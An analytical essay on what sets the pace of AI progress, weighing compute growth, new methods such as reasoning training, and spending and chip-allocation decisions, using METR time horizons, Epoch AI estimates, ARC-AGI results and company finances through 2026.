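METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January with an expanded suite of 228 tasks. It re-tested only models from 2023 onwards, so the trend back to 2019 combines old and new estimates. The table shows METR's doubling times and the growth they imply. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so the third column is also roughly how fast the company's research compute would have had to grow each year.

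| Period and task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed relative to 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, old and new estimates combined | 196 days | 3.6 times | 1 |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6 times | 1.2 |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.5 |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10 times | 1.8 |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17 times | 2.2 |

Later reports give a doubling time of about four months, close to the one in the third row. Globaia, an educational site that republishes METR's data, gives 129 days for the trend since 2023. These comparisons understate the acceleration somewhat, because the 2019–2025 trend includes the faster years.

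Progress on the ECI sped up as well. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons from October 2024. To match the acceleration, compute growth would have had to become between 1.2 and 2.2 times as fast, depending on the measure and the starting date.

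### How much of the acceleration comes from measurement

METR's choice of tasks accounts for part of it. The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, mainly by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 per cent, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell 35 and 57 per cent. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

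Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

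This could have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was, because leading models were crossing that range. But it doesn't explain the rapid growth that followed. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of under four months. Both models were beyond the flat stretch. The uncertainty is large, though. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 170 minutes, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time would be about six months, close to the old trend.

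The essay *General capability* objects more broadly that the distances between scores on indices such as the ECI depend on modelling assumptions. An apparent acceleration could therefore come from the choice of scale rather than from faster progress. This weakens the evidence for proportionality as much as the evidence against it, because both depend on the scale.

Measurement problems make the size of the acceleration uncertain, but they can't easily account for all of it, because two quite different measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, both began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including these two.

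### Whether compute grew faster

OpenAI's compute did not grow fast enough to explain the larger estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the company used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its compute therefore grew 3.7 times in the first year and 4.5 times in the second. If progress were proportional to compute, compute would have had to grow about 7 times a year to match the trend since 2023, and 17 times a year to match the fastest trend since 2024. Even at the top of Epoch's range for 2025, about 2.2 million, it grew only 5.7 times that year.

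These figures include compute for serving customers. Research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Spending reports that Epoch AI collected for 2024 suggest a share of about two thirds that year, with $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference. If these approximate shares are right, research compute grew by only about 3.3 times in 2025, which makes the gap wider.

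A delay between compute and capability does not seem to save the claim. Developers need time to install chips, run experiments and train models, so progress in 2024 could reflect earlier purchases, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. But the relevant quantity is the compute that leading developers used for research. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, and a delay would shift that growth in time without making it faster.

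Proportionality therefore does not explain the fastest METR trend. It comes closer to explaining the 40 per cent acceleration that Epoch AI found in the same data, which would require compute to grow about sixfold a year. That is still faster than Epoch's central estimates for OpenAI, but the gap is small enough for errors in both measurements to matter.

### Reinforcement learning and the division of compute

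A change of method fits the timing better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. It also found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave better predictions than the other trends it tested for most of the measures that had accelerated.

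A defender of proportionality can accept this, because the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models used to estimate ε were not reasoning models, and reinforcement learning may give a larger gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Progress would then still be proportional to compute growth, but at a higher rate. However, the defender would have to concede that a new method more than doubled the pace on this measure while compute grew at about its usual speed.

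The acceleration might also be temporary. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and progress should slow. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. According to Globaia, the best ECI score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year.

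Developers can also make training runs larger without increasing their research budget. Final training runs take around a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments. If a company doubled that share to a fifth within a year, Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that progress would be nearly a quarter faster that year. A company can double the share only a few times before it runs short of compute for experiments.

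### AI systems that speed up research

A second acceleration, at Anthropic, is harder to reconcile with the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Whitfill worked on, measured this acceleration at 1.9-fold. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after ruling out faster growth in training compute, attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to the use of AI, but called the figure very uncertain. Staff mainly used AI systems as assistants. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, according to Globaia's summary, so AI help built up gradually. AI help is also unlikely to explain the acceleration of 2024, when the models were much weaker.

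The result would be difficult to explain with experimental compute alone. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if training compute keeps growing at the old rate, assumed here to be 3.6-fold a year, a lasting 1.9-fold acceleration requires experimental compute to grow at least 30-fold a year. The world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. One company can grow its compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chips, but it can't sustain 30-fold annual growth for long.

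In the version of the equations that includes research labour, labour would also have to grow close to 30-fold a year. Hiring people can't supply this, but AI systems that do part of the work conceivably could. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

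The acceleration itself may be smaller. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times, and it warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up after trailing its competitors in 2025, but it may be too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

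A single large training run could also be mistaken for a faster trend. Globaia reports that three writers at the publication Scheme raise this possibility and suggest that the true acceleration would then be 1.2 to 1.5 times. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR's access to training data gives its judgment on compute more weight than an outsider's guess, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking it.

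Supporters of the compute view can correctly reply that AI assistants run on chips too, so their work is another use of compute. But the benefit also depends on how capable the assistants are, because a newer model can do more useful research than an older one on the same chips. When it does, progress in capability feeds back into the discovery of methods. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this effect when they made experimental compute the only input.

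Compute growth may still catch up with the faster growth in capability. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. If companies spend that money on chips, compute and capability will again grow at similar rates, although this time the gain in capability will have come first.

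## The view that new methods set the pace and compute only limits it

If capability sometimes rises before compute does, something else must have raised it, and some researchers credit new methods. They accept that AI needs compute and that chip supply limits progress. But they argue that how much capability developers get from their chips depends on ideas, and that no one can use a forecast of chip production to predict when the next important idea will arrive.

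Supporters of this view disagree with supporters of the compute view largely about how researchers find good methods. If most promising ideas work, ideas are the scarce input, and a researcher who learned the best methods of 2035 could use many of them on today's chips. If ideas are plentiful but most fail, researchers advance by ruling out the bad ones, and more experimental compute makes that faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers some support for the second possibility. It cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at a small scale but not at a large one.

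### Early evidence that compute was not scarce

In 2018, the argument that new methods set the pace rested partly on DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest to train neural networks quickly and cheaply. One task was to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The baseline entry took 10 days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, contestants could complete the task in 30 minutes for $14.

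New chips and larger clusters explain part of the gain. But training time also fell from 15 hours to 3 on the same type of machine with eight Nvidia chips, and from 12.5 hours to under 3 on a single Google processor. Contestants mostly used known techniques, such as starting with small images and enlarging them during training. Most researchers hadn't bothered to use them, which suggests they weren't short of compute.

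Another explanation is that extra compute cost researchers less than the engineering time. In that case, engineering can replace some compute, but compute may still have mattered a great deal. ImageNet was also nearly solved by then, and needed about a ten-thousandth of the compute that DeepMind had used for its Go program AlphaGo. Researchers working on harder problems may have faced a much worse shortage of chips.

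In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. *Resource Democratization*, the peer-reviewed version of the survey by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports few differences between academic and industry researchers.

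Compute mattered more when researchers had to change a project. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the results, over three quarters of researchers gave problems with access to compute as a reason for revising projects. Fifty-nine per cent said compute had contributed most to AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40 per cent expected it to be the main driver over the next.

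The survey has limited bearing on the pace of the most advanced systems. It asked people about their own projects, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, later urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", but the dispute over pace is mostly about those few models.

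### How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

If methods drive progress, developers should need less training compute over time to reach the same capability, and they do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold reduction each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

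S = k × ln(F) + b

where S is a model's capability score, F its training compute, k the benefit of more compute, and b the quality of the methods and data. They first estimate k from models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Then they calculate b for each leading model and see how fast it rises.

On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's gain without better methods, a developer would have had to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

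The plausible range runs from 1 to 50, largely because k comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and twentyfold. In the calculation, a lower k means that less of the observed improvement comes from compute and more from methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

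Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got higher figures with a simpler method. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took fixed levels on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each one. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold by a weighted average.

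The results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and one commenter on the post called the method unreliable for that reason. The 30,000-fold result shows one of the problems. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. xAI had used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic; training had not become ten times as efficient in a week. However, when Scher removed Grok 3 and a large Llama model that the commenter also suspected, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold.

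| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods of their time | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, overall judgment on catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, informal best guess including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

A direct comparison of two models gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

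New algorithms may account for only part of these gains. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI finds the two designs fairly similar. It thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. It also points to scale-dependent improvements, which are methods whose advantage grows with training compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern language-model design with an older one and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold if extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. Scale-dependent improvements account for most of that gain.

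### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for something a model can already do. The pace of AI progress depends on how quickly the best models improve, and methods that help developers catch up may not speed up that improvement.

A developer that is catching up knows the capability is possible and often knows roughly how its competitor achieved it. It can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, which works under US export restrictions, come close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

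The usual efficiency figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later another matches it with 10^25 FLOP by training on its outputs. The second developer could not have done this without the first developer's 10^26 FLOP run. Measured efficiency has risen tenfold, but the best model is no better than before.

Some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. As a check on the trend, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer model outperformed the older one with a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it reasoned at length before answering.

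Fast catch-up means that a lead in compute doesn't protect a capability for long, but it doesn't show that the best models would keep improving if nobody bought more chips. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is more relevant because they excluded models known to be distilled. It implies that if training compute stayed fixed, better methods would raise the best score by about 0.3 units a year, or somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. But researchers discovered those methods while their experimental compute was growing quickly, so the figure doesn't show what they would have found without that growth.

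### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute for each new generation of its GPT models. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its first stage of training alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

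GPT-5 was still clearly the better model. Ho and colleagues score it at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress among the best models. By their rough conversion, that gap corresponds to a time horizon eight times as long.

The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in post-training, developers improve its answers and its ability to carry out tasks. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. The reasoning methods of 2024 made post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200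 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better result. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and experimental compute to do so. If so, compute constrained the project even though the final training run was small.

Supporters of the compute view can also point out that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, most of which goes to experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a model's own training compute determines its capability, but not to the claim that growth in experimental compute determines how fast methods improve.

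Developers also can't repeat this saving indefinitely, because post-training can grow faster than the total training budget only while it is a small share of that budget. Post-training compute was growing as much as tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI announced the model in *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it credited years of research and major investment in pre-training and reinforcement learning. This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the announcement gives no amounts.

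The arrival of reasoning models is also a test of whether new methods make progress unpredictable. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best scores forward from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released the first of these models. The projection only slightly underestimated the scores of the following year's models, so even a major new method caused a fairly small error in a one-year forecast. They also date the acceleration in their scores to April 2024, before reasoning models existed, but that date is uncertain because their procedure found an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated cases that contained none.

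### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, offers a longer test of scaling without new methods. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

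For years, larger language models made little progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. Then a preview version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 75.7 per cent. ARC Prize concluded, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

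Later models support that conclusion. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the newest language models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026 when they had to answer without reasoning first. Developers had greatly increased their compute by then, but this helped little without the new method.

The new method uses a lot of compute. At the cheaper of two settings, o3 produced about 335,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, for each puzzle. This cost $26 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. With 172 times the compute, the score rose to 87.5 per cent, at $4,560 a puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. In Mackie's terms, the method and the compute were parts of the same sufficient set, because reasoning made it worthwhile to use far more compute on each answer and needed that compute to work.

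Developers may also have raised scores by using compute to train later models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that they did this, deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, and developers can repeat this millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number code for colours, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

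ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A system's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The best AI systems scored below 1 per cent that month. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. These results come from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

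The change of harness is strong evidence that methods matter, because the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000 with the same model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the new harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent came from better methods and how much from more compute, because OpenAI invested heavily in both research and training for Astra.

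### Whether the present kind of model can reach human level

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further, arguing that no amount of scaling will bring large language models to human-level intelligence. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that adding compute and data to current models would lead to AI that matches or surpasses people, as zohaibahd reports in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

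Results since then have weakened one common reason for this doubt, the belief that such models can't cope with unfamiliar problems. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But these are small games on a grid, with clear conditions for winning, and human intelligence covers much more. ARC Prize warned in 2024 that success on its first benchmark would not mean human-level intelligence.

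The results also don't settle whether scaling alone is enough, because Astra combines a large model with reasoning methods. If those methods make it a new kind of model, its success fits LeCun's claim. If Astra still counts as a large language model, the claim looks less likely, but only a model that matched people across a much wider range of abilities would refute it. LeCun could make the claim easier to test by saying which methods count as new and naming tasks that models without them will never manage.

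Even if LeCun is right about the ceiling, compute could still determine the pace for as long as models remain well below it.

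## The view that spending and allocation decisions set the pace

Before a chip can contribute to AI progress, someone has to order it, assign it to research and run it. Even if compute is the immediate cause of progress, these decisions may be the underlying cause. People who emphasise them argue that forecasting compute means forecasting what a few companies, lenders and governments will choose to do.

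The compute that a developer uses for research, including training, is

R = W × s × r

where W is the world's stock of working AI chips, s the developer's share of them, and r the fraction of that share it gives to research. Orders placed a year or more earlier largely determine W, within the limits of what factories and power companies can build. Developers compete for s by signing contracts. Each developer chooses r for itself, and can set it to zero by stopping research.

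Historians had a similar dispute long before modern AI. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops in its own sequence and shapes society. He pointed out that several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technologies rarely appear far ahead of their predecessors. But he thought technology had this much power mainly in a period when capitalism had sped up technical change and societies had few means of controlling it. His critics replied that the sequence depends on choices. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that the bicycle could have developed differently, because young men who wanted to race and riders who wanted safety preferred different designs.

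Determinism predicts that competing AI companies will buy and use chips in much the same way, regardless of who leads them. If decisions set the pace, companies in similar positions should sometimes choose differently, with lasting effects on their progress.

### Why longer projects may slow investment

Epoch AI argues in an essay on lead times that investors will slow the growth of compute before it reaches any physical limit. Nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, and buying it all at once would be ruinous if the returns were disappointing. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait until the resulting products reach customers, and then decide whether to continue.

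Each round of investment takes longer than the one before. The lead time, from planning a new AI model to deploying it, rises with the size of the investment because larger projects require more construction.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
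| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. The end of its essay is less definite, mentioning eight months and calling four months plausible. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so a single one-year delay per step would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI's date is later because it lets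 the delays accumulate as compute grows.

Progress might not slow immediately. Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their total compute. Experiments would suffer before growth in training compute slowed.

The essay also discusses ways to avoid the delay. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding. Better benchmarks could tell investors what a model will earn before customers use it, so investors would no longer have a reason to wait.

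### Whether investors have waited

Anthropic's expansion is a good test of the argument. The company announced a $50 billion investment in US infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

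The lenders did want protection. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from those chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5 per cent interest compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. The money arrives in about 16 stages, as the chips are delivered. Epoch AI had predicted similar step-by-step investment, but with each step depending on what earlier chips had earned.

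Spending has accelerated since the lead-time essay. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the essay.

The world's supply has not accelerated in the same way. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with weak signs of a further slowdown. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than this, partly because they took a larger share of the total. The lead-time argument's forecast has therefore been wrong so far for these two companies, but it could still be right for the industry.

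Investors have also seen unusually good returns. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Disappointing revenue would test investors' patience more severely. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then more slowly to $16.8 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* notes that the company has committed to paying for so much compute that it will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. If demand is close to saturation, Anthropic could struggle to pay for that compute, and lenders might become more cautious about lending to any AI developer.

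### Two companies that ordered different amounts

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, but they disagreed openly about how much compute to buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Two months later, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors.

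Investors at first approved of Anthropic's caution. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. OpenAI defended itself that month in a memo to investors, described by Quartz (2026). It put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and called Anthropic short of compute.

Anthropic had ordered less, which soon raised its costs. It rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI as part of a deal costing up to $15 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it made short-term commitments for $5 billion of capacity, which cost significantly more than long contracts would have. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic named these commitments as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter.

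The two companies' orders differed enough to matter, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI's capacity was tripling each year, so its lead of 1.9 gigawatts to Anthropic's 1.4 amounted to about three months of growth. The gap looks larger when measured by spending. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on rented compute in 2025, which corresponds to about ten months of growth at the same rate. Neither comparison is firm, because the capacity figure for Anthropic is OpenAI's estimate of a competitor and the spending figures come from press reports.

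Ordering less compute did not visibly slow Anthropic's research. The acceleration that METR measured there began around October 2025, when the company had fewer chips than OpenAI. More compute might have made progress faster still, but the case shows that a developer's total compute is a poor guide to its pace over a year or so, partly because developers divide their compute differently.

### How much a larger share can add

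Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how the world's AI compute was divided at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three developers had 20 to 30 per cent of the AI compute that was running.

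Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also needed chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. If their AI laboratories got half of it, which is a rough guess, those two laboratories account for another 15 per cent. The five best-equipped developers together probably got less than half of the world's AI compute, with the rest going to uses such as smaller companies' models and systems that recommend posts.

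A developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by increasing its share of total compute. New capacity doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a developer that doubles its share gets as much compute as it would by keeping its old share and waiting about nine months.

But OpenAI already had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so its share can double only about three times before it reaches 100 per cent. Even if OpenAI took every AI chip in the world, the gain would equal 25 to 30 months of supply growth. Competitors want chips too, so the real limit is much lower.

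The leading developers could quickly run out of room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two start with 20 per cent of the world's stock between them and quadruple their compute each year while that stock triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

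Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if annual spending stayed flat, and newer chips would be better. But a developer could no longer grow faster than the industry by signing larger contracts.

The research fraction r has the same kind of limit. A developer that raises r from a half to three quarters gets 50 per cent more research compute, about as much as five months of supply growth would add. Starting from a half, it can at most double its research compute, and to do that it would have to stop serving customers entirely.

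### Competition from customers

Customers also want more compute each year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines whether supply can keep up by estimating how many tokens the world's chips could produce and how many tokens users want.

For supply, it imagines that two recent types of Nvidia chip, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, all run Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. The chips handle each request in two stages. They process the whole input together, then write the answer one token at a time. Both stages require calculation and the movement of data from memory, which can happen simultaneously, so the slower of the two sets the time:

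t = max(t_calculation, t_memory)

Calculation usually limits the speed of the first stage, and memory the speed of the second. Overlapping the two stages for different requests saves further time. Epoch AI then used 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model to correct the estimate for inefficiencies in real systems.

The result depends heavily on input length. The chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for inputs of 25,000, and 500 million for inputs of 128,000. Long inputs are common when AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, work on software. For a fixed model size and input length, the supply of tokens grows about 3.4-fold a year.

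Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and an outside estimate puts growth across all providers at about the same rate. Epoch AI also estimated what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Apple and Meta do. The result was a range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will roughly triple each year. With supply starting at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in four or five months if demand starts at the top of Epoch AI's range, but only after about three years if it starts at the bottom. That range is much too wide to predict when a shortage would begin.

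The growth rates are uncertain too. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the recorded tokens were, and some of the growth may come from small models that need little compute. Prices have also changed. Epoch AI later estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would still more than double each year relative to that capacity.

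Other evidence shows customers were already short of compute. Anthropic lowered usage limits at busy hours and encouraged people to use Claude at other times. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Axios concluded that even record spending of nearly $700 billion by the large cloud companies would not buy enough compute to meet full demand.

The shortage seems to have hurt research less than deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that it limits deployment greatly and research a little. Figures from Anthropic's accounts, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also suggest that the company protected research.

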